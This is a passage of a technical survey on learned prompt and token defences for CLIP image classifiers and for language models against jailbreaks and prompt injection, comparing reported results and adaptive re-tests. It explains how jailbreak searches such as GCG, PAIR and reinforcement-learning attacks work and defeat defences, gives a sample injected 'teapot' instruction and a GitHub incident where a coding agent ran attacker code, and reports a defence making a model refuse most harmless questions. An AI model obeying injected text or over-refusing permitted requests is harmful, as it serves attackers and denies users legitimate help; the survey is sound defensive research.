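### Image tokens, and modules that correct features

Tokens on the image side can change the features themselves. Zhang and colleagues tested image-only tokens (AdvPT-V) and separate tokens on both sides (AdvPT-VLI), inserted at several layers. With AdvPT-V, the attack moved the features by 4.87 instead of 8.67. Developers who train such tokens normally compute the attack with the tokens in place, as in ADAPT for vision transformers. For example, *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024) trains tokens on both sides and includes them in the attacker's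 loss. This makes training slower. On a dataset of pet photographs, AdvPT-V took 91 minutes to train, while the text-only AdvPT took 34.

NAP-Tuning adds small networks called TokenRefiners. At each of the 12 layers, on both the image and text sides, a two-layer network computes a correction from each token's vector, and a shortcut connection adds it to the original. The layer then processes the corrected tokens together with the learned ones. Because the correction depends on the input, TokenRefiners can do more than a fixed vector can, but using them means NAP-Tuning is not purely an added-token defence.

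Zhang and colleagues trained it for 90 passes over 16 images per class, with five-step PGD at 1/255 against the whole model. The loss is the clean loss plus α times the loss on attacked images. During training, α rises along an S-shaped curve from about 0.03 to almost 5, so the model learns the task first and robustness later. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for ViT-B/16 on the 11 datasets. FAP and APD are earlier methods with tokens on both sides, and M-Attack is a black-box attack.

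| Method | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | M-Attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 65.3 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 25.4 |
| AdvPT (text) | 73.9 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 31.1 |
| AdvPT-V (image) | 54.4 | 21.0 | 16.4 | 39.4 |
| AdvPT-VLI (both) | 51.1 | 20.5 | 16.6 | 41.9 |
| FAP (both) | 68.5 | 37.8 | 16.1 | 41.0 |
| APD (both) | 67.5 | 40.7 | 13.6 | 38.6 |
| NAP-Tuning | 73.5 | 49.9 | 48.9 | 58.8 |

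The test attack probably used gradients through the whole defence. Zhang and colleagues say that the attacker has both encoders and the learned text prompt, but their formula for the attack omits the image tokens and the refiners. However, in a test with larger perturbations, a model trained at 1/255 kept 86.5% accuracy at 1/255, 17.1% at 4/255 and 0.1% at 8/255. Its clean accuracy of 96.1% matches the one for Flowers, where the black-box M-Attack at 8/255 left 76.5%. An attack that missed part of the defence would be unlikely to reduce accuracy to 0.1%. The 48.9% is therefore good evidence of robustness to an informed attacker, though only for changes of a single brightness step per pixel.

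NAP-Tuning's lead over other methods is less certain than the 32 points in the AutoAttack column suggest. AdvPT-V and AdvPT-VLI classify clean flowers less well than plain CLIP (about 54% against 70.7%), which would be strange if they had been trained on flowers. *TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same AutoAttack scores, 16.3% and 17.2%, for such prompts trained only on ImageNet, whereas NAP-Tuning had 16 training images for every class in each dataset. FAP's accuracy on Flowers also drops surprisingly far, from 75.3% under PGD to 19.4% under AutoAttack at the same perturbation size. NAP-Tuning's nine-point lead over APD under PGD is probably a fairer estimate.

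NAP-Tuning's clean average also combines large gains on some datasets with losses on others. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 83.0% on satellite images and from 24.7% to 56.3% on aircraft, but fell from 66.7% to 57.6% on ImageNet and from 85.8% to 60.6% on food.

It isn't clear how much the tokens contribute. Varying the number of text tokens from 1 to 16 made little difference, whereas removing the refiners made adversarial training collapse to near-random accuracy. The method also takes substantial time to train. On the pet photographs it took 99 minutes, compared with 123 for fine-tuning the encoder with TeCoA.

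### Prompts that overfit to the training classes

Wang and colleagues also trained NAP-Tuning on ImageNet alone and tested it on the other datasets without further training. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 24.9% on ImageNet, close to the 28.3% that Zhang and colleagues report, but on Flowers it was 5.5% instead of 86.2%. The average over all 11 datasets fell to 15.1%. Most of the robustness applied only to classes in the training data, which is a serious drawback for a model that people choose because it can handle new classes.

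*Learning What Not to Learn* reports that as APT training continues, the loss on attacked images of the training classes stays level or falls, while the loss on attacked images of other classes rises. The paper calls this robust generalization overfitting and attributes it to shortcuts, which are features that withstand attacks on the training classes but are irrelevant to other classes.

A two-dimensional example in the paper shows how this can happen. Images of the positive training class centre on (1.5, 3.0), where the first number is a meaningful feature and the second is a shortcut. The negative class centres on (−1.5, −3.0). The shortcut separates the classes by twice as much as the meaningful feature, so training favours it. For new classes the shortcut reverses, putting the positive class at (1.5, −3.0). A classifier that adds the two numbers gives 4.5 for the old positive class but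 −1.5 for the new one, while a classifier that uses only the first number gives 1.5 for both.

Adversarial disentangled prompt tuning tries to capture the shortcuts in separate decoy prompts and steer the real prompt away from them. Let $t_H$ be the text vectors of the handwritten prompt, $t_d$ those of a decoy and *t* those of the real, or target, prompt. In each step, the method attacks the images with the target prompt in place, picks a decoy at random and minimises two losses in turn:

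$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{decoy}}=\mathrm{CE}(x',t_d,y)+\alpha\cos(t_d,t_H)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}=\mathrm{CE}(x',t,y)+\beta\|t-t_H\|_1+\lambda\cos^2(\bar t,\bar t_d)$$

The decoy must classify the attacked images correctly while pointing away from the handwritten prompt, which pushes it towards shortcuts. The target prompt must also classify them correctly, but stay close to the handwritten prompt and perpendicular to the decoy (the bars denote averages over classes). The defender discards the decoys after training, so a query takes 1.72 milliseconds, about the same as with APT. Training on ImageNet takes 9.65 hours instead of 5.83.

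For the main test, the paper split the classes of each of the 11 datasets into two groups and trained the prompt on 16 images per class from one group. The backbone was TeCoA's ViT-B/32, and the perturbation limit was 4/255. The test attack was 100-step PGD, run with the learned prompt in place. The figures are average percentages.

| Prompt | Training classes: clean / PGD | New classes: clean / PGD |
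|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 44.51 / 14.62 | 42.16 / 16.14 |
| APT (text) | 58.62 / 27.40 | 30.13 / 10.96 |
| Adversarial disentangled (text) | 60.04 / 27.48 | 38.98 / 15.65 |
| FAP (both sides) | 58.00 / 27.96 | 39.77 / 16.17 |
| Adversarial disentangled (both sides) | 56.82 / 28.52 | 41.39 / 17.76 |

The method recovers most of the accuracy that APT loses on new classes, but the text-only version is still slightly worse there than the handwritten prompt, on both clean and attacked images. The same holds for two other robust encoders. With a larger TeCoA model, accuracy under attack on new classes was 40.04% for the handwritten prompt and 38.01% for the text-only version. With FARE, another adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, it was 20.95% and 20.31%. Only the version with tokens on both the text and image sides improved robustness on new classes, by 1.6 points in the table and 4.8 points with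 FARE.

The paper's theorem points the same way. It splits each image vector into a meaningful part and a shortcut part of length at most *B*, and assumes that the handwritten prompt classifies the meaningful part correctly with a margin of at least γ. The learned prompt is then also correct if

$$\gamma>2\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}+2B\,\varepsilon_{U}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$ is the largest distance between a learned text vector and its handwritten counterpart, and $\varepsilon_U$ is the largest shortcut component in a learned vector. The guarantee covers only images whose meaningful part the handwritten prompt already gets right, so it gives no reason to expect an improvement over that prompt.

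The decoys influence the target prompt only through the λ term, so an ablation that removes this term leaves APT plus a tether to the handwritten prompt. This version reached 37.52% clean and 13.16% robust accuracy on new classes. The tether therefore accounts for most of the recovery in clean accuracy, and the decoys add about 2.5 points of robust accuracy.

This defence has faced the most specific adaptive attack of any in this section. The attacker uses the discarded decoys to find the three classes an image is most likely to be confused with, runs PGD towards each and keeps the best result. The attack reduced robust accuracy from 27.48% to 23.62% on the training classes and from 15.65% to 13.66% on new ones. In a separate test on ten of the datasets, AutoAttack, which does not use the decoys, reduced accuracy on new classes by almost the same proportion, from 14.41% to 12.59%. Knowing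 the decoys therefore seems to help an attacker little, and the tests support the defence's robustness, although it is low.

### Tuning a new prompt for every image

Test-time methods avoid overfitting to training classes by adjusting the prompt for each image. The defender has no label for the image and doesn't know whether it has been attacked, so the tuning loss can't use either piece of information.

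Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, tune four text tokens, starting from "a photo of a". The system makes randomly altered copies of the image, or views, and keeps a set *B* of those with the most confident predictions. An earlier method minimised the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the average prediction $\bar p$, which splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\Big(H(p^b)+\mathrm{KL}(p^b\,\|\,\bar p)\Big)$$

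The KL part pulls every view towards the average. If the attacked original is among the views, it distorts that average, so R-TPT drops the KL part and only makes each view's prediction more confident. After one tuning step, it averages the predictions of all the views, giving more weight to those that resemble their neighbours.

Nearly all of the protection comes from the averaging. On eight datasets, with a convolutional version of CLIP and attacks at 1/255, plain CLIP kept 2.4% accuracy and tuning alone raised this to 3.6%. Plain averaging without tuning gave 41.3%, weighted averaging gave 44.3%, and the full method gave 45.8%. On the aircraft dataset, accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy for every method, so the attack seems to have had no effect. Sheng and colleagues computed the attacks on CLIP before adaptation because they reasoned that real attackers wouldn't know the defence.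 Cropping or otherwise altering an image disturbs a perturbation built for the original, much as mirroring did in the tests of Belousov and colleagues.

TAME tunes tokens on both sides, starting from prompts that have already had adversarial training on ImageNet. For each image it does the following:

1. Make 255 randomly cropped or mirrored copies and keep the most confident tenth of all 256 views.
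2. Use a small routing network to mix five "expert" prompts into one, with shares that depend on the image.
3. Adjust the experts and the router with one optimiser step, then classify the image.
4. Reset everything before the next image.

The loss in step 3 contains the entropy of the average prediction and a term that keeps the experts in use and distinct from one another. Its most important part compares the mean and variance of the image's tokens at each layer with reference values from ImageNet, recorded once with a robust prompt and once with an ordinary one. On ImageNet, the untuned prompts had 25.31% accuracy under PGD. Tuning raised this to 30.46% with the entropy term, 57.63% with the comparison to reference values, and 61.70% with both.

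Clean accuracy averages 63.4% over the 11 datasets, compared with 63.0% for the same prompts without tuning. The next table gives average accuracy under attack at 1/255 for ViT-B/16. TAPT (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is TAME's predecessor and uses a single prompt.

| Method | Tuned for each image | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tokens on both sides | no | 22.7 | 17.2 |
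| NAP-Tuning, trained on ImageNet | no | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| TAME's expert prompts without tuning | no | 25.7 | 10.8 |
| R-TPT | yes | 48.9 | 51.4 |
| TAPT | yes | 48.1 | 53.8 |
| TAME | yes | 51.6 | 54.1 |

The mixture of experts adds 3.5 points over a single prompt under PGD and 0.3 points under AutoAttack, so most of the gain comes from prompt tuning itself rather than the mixture.

But these scores don't measure robustness to an attacker who knows about the tuning. Wang and colleagues describe their setting as white-box, with an attacker who has the model's weights and perturbs the image "prior to inference", but their attack formula includes neither the learned prompt nor the tuning step. AutoAttack should do at least about as much damage as PGD. In the table, it does so for all three fixed defences, but all three tuned ones score higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. We would expect this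 if the attacks targeted the model before tuning, because AutoAttack's images often only just fool the model they were made for.

The 54.1% is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against an informed attacker. Even against the attacks used here, accuracy depends heavily on perturbation size. Under PGD at 4/255, TAME kept 18.3% accuracy with one tuning step and 28.8% with four.

*Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes ignoring the tuning as the standard way to evaluate test-time defences of CLIP, on the assumption that the attacker has the public model but doesn't know about the defence. This can distort comparisons with other kinds of defence. In *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026), a tuning method guided by attention had 40.3% accuracy under attack on eight datasets, against 32.2% for TeCoA. TeCoA's clean accuracy was 33.4%, so the attack lowered it by only about one point. Sheng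 and colleagues report the same clean accuracy for TeCoA but 13.1% under attack at 4/255, in a test that seems to have attacked TeCoA itself. The perturbation sizes may differ, but the 32.2% looks like the result of a transfer attack from plain CLIP.

Tuning is also slow because it needs backpropagation for every query, as *AGC* (2026) notes. TAME adds 0.17 seconds per image on an Nvidia H200 data-centre chip, about a hundred times as long as a fixed prompt takes on an older card. R-TPT takes 0.58 seconds with 64 views. Using 16 views cuts this to 0.20 seconds and lowers robust accuracy by only one point. *SS-TPT* (2026) weights views by their quality so that a few are enough.

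### What an attack through the tuning step would involve

Let $p'(x)$ be the prompt after tuning on image *x*. The attacker wants to increase the loss of the tuned system, whose gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{dL}{dx}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\Big|_{p'}+\Big(\frac{\partial p'}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial p'}$$

The left-hand part treats the tuned prompt as a constant. The right-hand part accounts for how the pixels affect the tuning, and requires second derivatives. It may also be of little use, because the first step of an Adam-type optimiser moves each number in the prompt by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. Most small pixel changes therefore barely alter the tuned prompt, but it jumps when a gradient changes sign. An attack that relied on the right-hand part could fail because of gradient obfuscation.

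A simpler attack would tune the prompt on the current image at each PGD step, then hold it fixed while computing the gradient for the pixels. Because the views are random, the attacker should average the gradient over several draws, as in Expectation over Transformation. At TAME's speed, the tuning for a 100-step attack would take about 17 seconds per image, or three minutes with ten draws per step. For R-TPT, the attacker could probably skip the tuning and attack the average over views, since that averaging provides almost all of R-TPT's protection.

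Neither Sheng and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues include such an attack in their main experiments. Wang and colleagues show that accuracy can drop sharply if the tuning carries over from one attacked image to the next. Resetting the prompts every 32 images instead of after each one raised ImageNet accuracy slightly, to 62.76%, but never resetting them reduced it to 0.14%.

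## Optimised defensive prompts against jailbreaks

In language models, the added tokens can be ordinary text. A defensive prompt is a short string, found by an optimiser, that the developer attaches to every user message so that the model refuses harmful requests. Each token's vector must come from the model's vocabulary table. This restriction makes the search harder, but it lets the string work with models that accept only text, such as commercial models whose weights are secret.

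These prompts are meant to stop jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user, unlike in prompt injection.

### What changes when the input is text

The attacker has to choose each token in a text from a fixed list. Llama-2's list has 32,000 entries, so there are about $10^{90}$ possible strings of 20 tokens.

In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) also let the attacker write anything that fits within the maximum input length, except in the parts of the prompt that users can't edit, so a jailbreak doesn't have to resemble a harmless original prompt.

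Some attacks optimise individual tokens and usually produce gibberish. Others use a language model to write fluent requests. In PAIR, for example, an attacking model revises its prompt after each refusal, typically for up to 20 attempts. TAP explores several revisions at once and drops the unpromising ones. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) shows how much fluency affects a filter that looks for improbable text. It cites a finding that nearly 90% of the strings produced by GCG, the best-known token-level attack, have a perplexity above 1,000, but in its own tests with fluent jailbreaks, the filter caught none in 3,000 records.

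Success is also harder to measure than it is for image classifiers, whose answers are either right or wrong. Researchers usually have another language model judge whether a paragraph is harmful. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scored the same outputs with three automated judges and found that one defensive prompt, RPO, appeared to help or hurt depending on the judge. An attack optimised against a judge may also fool the judge instead of the model.

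### How GCG finds a jailbreak

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) appends a string to a harmful request and searches for the tokens that make the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The attacker writes that opening in advance and uses its negative log-probability as the loss *L*. Each step works as follows:

1. For every position in the string, compute the gradient of *L* with respect to the choice of token there.
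2. Use the gradient to list the most promising replacements for each position, typically 256 of them.
3. Make a few hundred copies of the string, each with one token swapped for a random entry from these lists.
4. Run the model on all the copies and keep the one with the lowest loss.

If $g_i$ is the gradient at position *i*, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, replacing token *a* with token *b* changes the loss by roughly

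$$\Delta L\approx g_i[b]-g_i[a]$$

This estimate is often poor because the vectors of two tokens may be far apart, so the last step computes the true losses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) give the usual settings as 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 evaluations of the model for one string of 20 tokens. Even with this much computation, they consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable.

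A defender can run the same search with a refusal as the desired opening.

### Robust Prompt Optimization

Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), the method of Zhou and colleagues, does this while attacking the model at intervals. Let *p* be the defensive suffix, *x* a harmful request and $\mathcal{A}(x)$ the set of its jailbroken versions. The objective is

$$\min_p \sum_x L_{\text{safe}}(\tilde x^*,p),\qquad \tilde x^*=\arg\min_{\tilde x\in\mathcal{A}(x)}L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde x,p)$$

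$L_{\text{safe}}$ is the negative log-probability of a refusal, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the negative log-probability of a harmful answer. Zhou and colleagues call this a minimax objective, by analogy with adversarial training. The analogy is loose because the attacker minimises $L_{\text{adv}}$ instead of maximising $L_{\text{safe}}$. The jailbreak that makes the chosen harmful answer most likely may not be the one that makes a refusal least likely.

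In practice, $\mathcal{A}(x)$ contains GCG strings, PAIR prompts and hand-written jailbreaks collected from a website. Every 50 steps, the algorithm generates new GCG and PAIR attacks with the current suffix in place, leaves the hand-written prompts unchanged, and picks the jailbreak with the lowest adversarial loss for each request. Between these updates, it improves the suffix by GCG-style token swaps, testing 64 candidates at a time. After 500 steps, the defender has a 20-token suffix to place after the user's message.

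The defence therefore faces new attacks only about ten times during training, whereas ADAPT, a method for image models, computes a new attack for every batch. Training also uses only 25 harmful requests, all run on Llama-2-7B. Zhou and colleagues report that finding a suffix takes a few hours and about an eighth of the computation needed to find a GCG string. They attribute this difference to the model's existing tendency to refuse, but testing 64 candidates per step instead of 512 could also explain it.

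### What RPO achieved in its own tests

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded without RPO and then with it. JailbreakBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests, and the HarmBench column averages six kinds of attack. The models are now several generations old.

| Model | PAIR, JailbreakBench | GCG, JailbreakBench | Hand-written, JailbreakBench | Average, HarmBench |
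|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82 → 16 | 58 → 0 | 79 → 70 | 48.0 → 29.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 9.7 → 3.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76 → 6 | 34 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 27.2 → 18.5 |
| GPT-4 | 50 → 6 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 19.2 → 15.7 |

The PAIR results for GPT-4 are striking because the suffix came from a different, much smaller model. On HarmBench, however, PAIR's success against GPT-4 fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%, and nearly two-thirds of the drop in average attack success came from GCG. Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to new attacks and a wider range of requests, including some to infringe copyright. New attacks can't explain the PAIR result, since PAIR was one of the three training attacks. The requests and the judging model both differ between the benchmarks, so either could be responsible.

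RPO also did little against hand-written jailbreak prompts on Vicuna, although these were in the training set too. They never succeeded against Llama-2, the model used for training, so the optimiser probably had little to correct. A simpler defence, having a model rephrase the user's message, cut their success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 15%.

Zhou and colleagues ran an adaptive test, in which the attacker optimised with the suffix in place. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 20% of the time, four points more than when the attacker did not adapt, and GCG succeeded 1% of the time after 500 steps. Neither attack succeeded on Llama-2. These results look much better than those for image tokens, where accuracy collapsed when the attacker took the tokens into account.

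### Training an attack string alongside the defence

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, update the attack more often. Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) keeps one attack string of 20 tokens and one defensive prefix of 15 tokens, both shared by all the training requests. In each of 100 rounds, it uses GCG-style swaps to move the attack string towards a harmful answer, and then updates the prefix to minimise

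$$\alpha L_{\text{benign}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{refusal}}$$

PAT's loss includes a benign term that rewards normal answers to 100 ordinary questions. RPO has no such term, so its loss doesn't penalise a suffix that makes the model refuse everything. However, PAT covers fewer kinds of attack than RPO because it trains only against token strings, not the fluent prompts that PAIR generates.

PAT's prefix goes before the user's message, so it can change how the model processes the request itself, whereas RPO's suffix can affect only what comes after the request.

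On Vicuna-7B, PAT lowered the average success of five attacks from 70.8% to 1.8%, and the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, rose slightly. When the attacker knew the defence, results were considerably worse:

| Attack on Vicuna-7B | No defence (%) | PAT (%) | PAT, adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92 | 1 | 23 |
| AutoDAN | 72 | 5 | 37 |
| PAIR | 79 | 1 | 21 |
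| TAP | 55 | 2 | 18 |

(The AutoDAN attack used here adds a loss term that makes its strings more readable than GCG's.) Mo and colleagues regard robustness to a fully informed attacker as an ideal and argue that defenders should aim to withstand attackers who don't know the prefix. But PAIR and TAP need only the model's replies, so anyone with an account can run them on the defended product without knowing the prefix. The large gap between the two PAT columns suggests that the main test used jailbreaks found on the unprotected model. If so, 21% is a better estimate of PAIR's success in practice than 1%. Attackers have also made models reveal their hidden instructions, which would expose the prefix.

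### Vectors instead of words

Zheng and colleagues (2024) use defensive tokens that need not be real words. Their method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), starts from a safety prompt and trains its vectors directly, as in prompt tuning. It first estimates a direction in the model's internal representations associated with refusal, then trains the prompt to move harmful requests along this direction and harmless ones the opposite way. A fixed prompt can do both because how strongly the model attends to it depends on the request.

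Continuous vectors are easier to optimise than words but tie the defence to one model. A developer can't send them to a commercial model that accepts only text, and another model's vectors have different meanings. In tests by Mo and colleagues, DRO lowered average attack success on Vicuna-7B to 10.0%, compared with 1.8% for PAT. On Llama-2-7B the figures were 1.0% and 0.8%. DRO's continuous vectors therefore brought no visible advantage in these tests, although the two methods also train for different objectives.

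### The 2025 re-test

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on twelve defences for language models, one of which was RPO. They argue that most developers test defences against fixed lists of old jailbreaks or against standard attacks run with too little computation. Their own attacks repeatedly propose inputs, score them, select the best and update the search. They used four versions of this loop, based on gradients, reinforcement learning, a genetic search guided by a language model, and human attackers.

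| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | RPO | 98% with reinforcement learning, 96% with gradients |
| | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret information | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
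| | Data Sentinel | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, while the others mainly address prompt injection. The percentages aren't a ranking, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure and chose whichever attack they expected to work against it.

MELON bears on whether defenders can rely on secret tokens. It runs the model again with a hidden dummy task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. Keeping this design secret lowered the attack success rate by only 19 percentage points, because the search did not need information about the design to find inputs that worked.

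More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On a subset where the automated search and the participants had the same targets, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded every time. RPO was not part of the competition, so its 98% came from automated attacks alone.

### Why the results for RPO differ so much

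Like PAIR, the reinforcement-learning attack uses a language model to write and revise jailbreaks. The attacking model has no safety training. For each request it runs 32 sessions of five attempts, or 160 in total, compared with about 20 for PAIR. The attack also updates the model's weights after each group of sessions to favour whatever worked, which PAIR does not do. Its successful prompts are fluent and use familiar devices such as a fictional setting. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that work with and without the defensive prompt.

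The gradient attack's 96% success rate is more surprising, because Zhou and colleagues also used GCG and reported 1% on Vicuna. Nasr and colleagues followed the published algorithm too, so they broke RPO without a new method. Computing effort is a likely explanation. Zhou and colleagues stopped after 500 steps, while Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics cards can beat it in a day. Differences in the target model, the requests and the judge could also account for part of the gap. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, so a lenient judge can't explain the 96%.

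If a GCG search fails to find a jailbreak within 500 steps, another search might still find one. A failed PGD attack on an image model is stronger evidence of robustness, because PGD tends to end at nearly the same loss wherever it starts, as Mądry and colleagues found. There is no comparable evidence that GCG gets close to the worst case.

Weak attacks affect training as much as testing. Adversarial training works for images because its inner attack is nearly as strong as anything the model will face later. RPO has the same structure, but its inner attacks are weak, so training optimises the suffix to resist weak attacks.

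### What RPO's theorem guarantees

Zhou and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee, which at first sight seems to conflict with a 98% success rate. It concerns the gain *G*, the reduction in attack success that the suffix brings. For an attacker of the same kind as in training, the average gain on *n* training requests is close to the gain on new ones:

$$P\big(G_{\text{train}}-G_{\text{new}}\ge\epsilon\big)\le e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

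With the 25 requests used to train RPO, the difference could be as large as 24 percentage points at 95% confidence. It could be even larger, because this bound assumes that the suffix was chosen independently of the requests, but RPO optimised the suffix to do well on them.

To cover a different attacker at test time, the full theorem adds a term containing the probability *p* that this attacker is stronger than the training attacker on a random request. The term is printed with a plus sign, which would mean that a stronger attacker improves the guarantee. The accompanying text says instead that protection may degrade as *p* rises, which is the only reading that makes sense. If the new attacker is stronger on almost every request, the theorem gives no guarantee. The attacks of Nasr and colleagues seem to fit that case, so their results don't contradict the theorem.

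### Tests of fixed prompts in 2026

Two comparisons published in 2026 suggest that learned prompts can fail even when the attacker doesn't adapt to them. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) started with 15 defences, dropped some because they made ordinary answers worse, and tested the rest against attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. RPO reduced attack success by an average of only 2.2% relative to the undefended models, and it lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 16.3% on three other models. A hand-written safety reminder reduced attack success by 18.1%, and two classifiers screening the input reduced it by 86.7%. Nasr and colleagues bypassed one of these classifiers, PromptGuard, more than 90% of the time, so its reduction would also be much smaller against an adaptive attacker.

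Their way of counting partly explains why RPO does so badly. Each type of attack gets a budget of 5 to 80 queries per request and counts as successful if any of them works. Suppose a prompt lowers the chance of success from 50% to 10% per attempt, which sounds like good protection. If the attempts are independent, an attacker with 36 of them still succeeds with probability

$$1-0.9^{36}\approx 0.98$$

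Real attackers can usually try again, so this measure reflects the actual risk better than the success rate of a single attempt. Luo and Han chose their attacks using undefended models and left out the strongest commercial models, partly because the attacks almost never worked on them in trial runs.

In *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared RPO, PAT and DRO on five open models. They were promoting a rival defence and don't say whether they rebuilt the attacks for each defensive prompt. The table gives the average attack success rate (%) across nine kinds of attack.

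| Model | No defence | RPO | PAT | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.8 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.6 | 3.5 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.4 | 3.0 | 21.3 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59.5 | 58.0 | 62.1 | 40.1 |
| OpenChat-7B | 71.2 | 71.4 | 69.3 | 62.9 |

On DeepSeek and OpenChat, which comply with many harmful requests, RPO and PAT provide almost no protection and DRO helps only moderately. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' own view that RPO strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse, so prompts of this kind can do little for a model that rarely refuses.

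RPO's figure on Vicuna is low because the model was refusing nearly everything. With the suffix, it properly answered only 11.8% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 90.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7% to 26.0%, about what guessing would give. Zhou and colleagues had reported a drop of one point on the same test and model. PAT and DRO also lowered Vicuna's score by more than ten points in the tests of Obidov and colleagues, but barely lowered the smaller Vicuna's score in those of Mo and colleagues. Different suffixes from separate training runs might explain part of this disagreement, as might the way each group scored the answers. It remains unclear how much these defences worsen answers for ordinary users.

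### Prompts that depend on the input or keep changing

Obidov and colleagues' defence generates a new vector for each request. A small network takes as input the model's internal representation of the request at a layer about two-thirds to four-fifths of the way through the model, and adds one vector to the sequence at that layer. On each of the five models, the average attack success rate was between 0.4% and 1.4%, and MMLU scores barely fell.

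Obidov and colleagues also trained a single fixed vector on the same data and inserted it at the same layer, which makes it an added token in the strict sense. Attack success was then 47.2% on Vicuna and 79.3% on OpenChat, both higher than with no defence. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the network's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The network is similar to a filter in this respect, and an attacker with access to the weights could optimise a harmful request so that the network treats it as harmless while its meaning stays the same. They don't report such an attack.

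*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) presents a defence against attackers who try repeatedly. A small language model rewrites every user message before the main model sees it, and continues to learn while in use. Whenever the main model refuses a message, the system treats that message as harmful and trains the rewriter to make refusals of similar messages more likely. The system updates the rewriter after every five inputs.

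A persistent attacker sends many near-copies of the same prompt, which could pull the rewriter too far in one direction. To prevent this, the method splits each gradient into a part $g^{\parallel}$ along the average direction of past updates and a part $g^{\perp}$ at right angles to it, and uses

$$g'=\lambda g^{\parallel}+g^{\perp},\qquad \lambda=0.01$$

so repeated pushes in the same direction have almost no effect. Leaving out this step raised attack success on Llama 3 by 10.9 points, more than leaving out any other part.

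The attacks ran against the defended system, so they could adapt to its replies. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, PAIR succeeded 98% of the time without a defence, 61% with a rewriter that had stopped learning and 31% with one that kept learning. It succeeded 81% of the time against Defensive Prompt Patch, a fixed optimised prompt similar to RPO. Continual updating helps against attackers who search by trial and error on the live system, although nearly a third of PAIR's attacks still succeeded.

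The rewriter learns only from messages that the main model refuses, so it can't learn from successful jailbreaks. Harmless messages that the model wrongly refuses also count as harmful, which could make wrongful refusals more common, although the system keeps training on old examples to limit this. An attacker could also search for a jailbreak on a private copy of an open model and send the live system only the finished prompt, which would leave the rewriter no failed attempts to learn from.

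## DefensiveTokens against prompt injection

DefensiveTokens are five learned vectors that a developer places in front of a language model's input so that the model ignores instructions hidden in the material it reads. They come from *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In a prompt injection, unlike a jailbreak, the user is harmless, and the attacker is a third party who wrote something the model will read, such as a web page or an email.

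### Instructions and data in one sequence

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the reviews of a kettle, and one reviewer has added a line telling any AI that reads the page to reply only with the word "teapot". A model that replies "teapot" has obeyed someone with no authority over it. The consequences are worse when the model can take actions as well as reply. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which an attacker created an issue on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and gave it a specially written title. A coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code.

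The developer usually knows which text is a trusted instruction, such as the user's request, and which is data, such as a retrieved page. Chen and colleagues mark this distinction with chat models' special delimiter tokens, putting the instruction in the system's part of the input and the data in the user's part. But delimiters only mark positions in the sequence. The model still processes all the text with the same attention layers, and it has been trained to follow instructions. Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, cites the PIArena benchmark, on which frontier models followed injected instructions in 31 to 92% of cases, although some had been specially trained against it.

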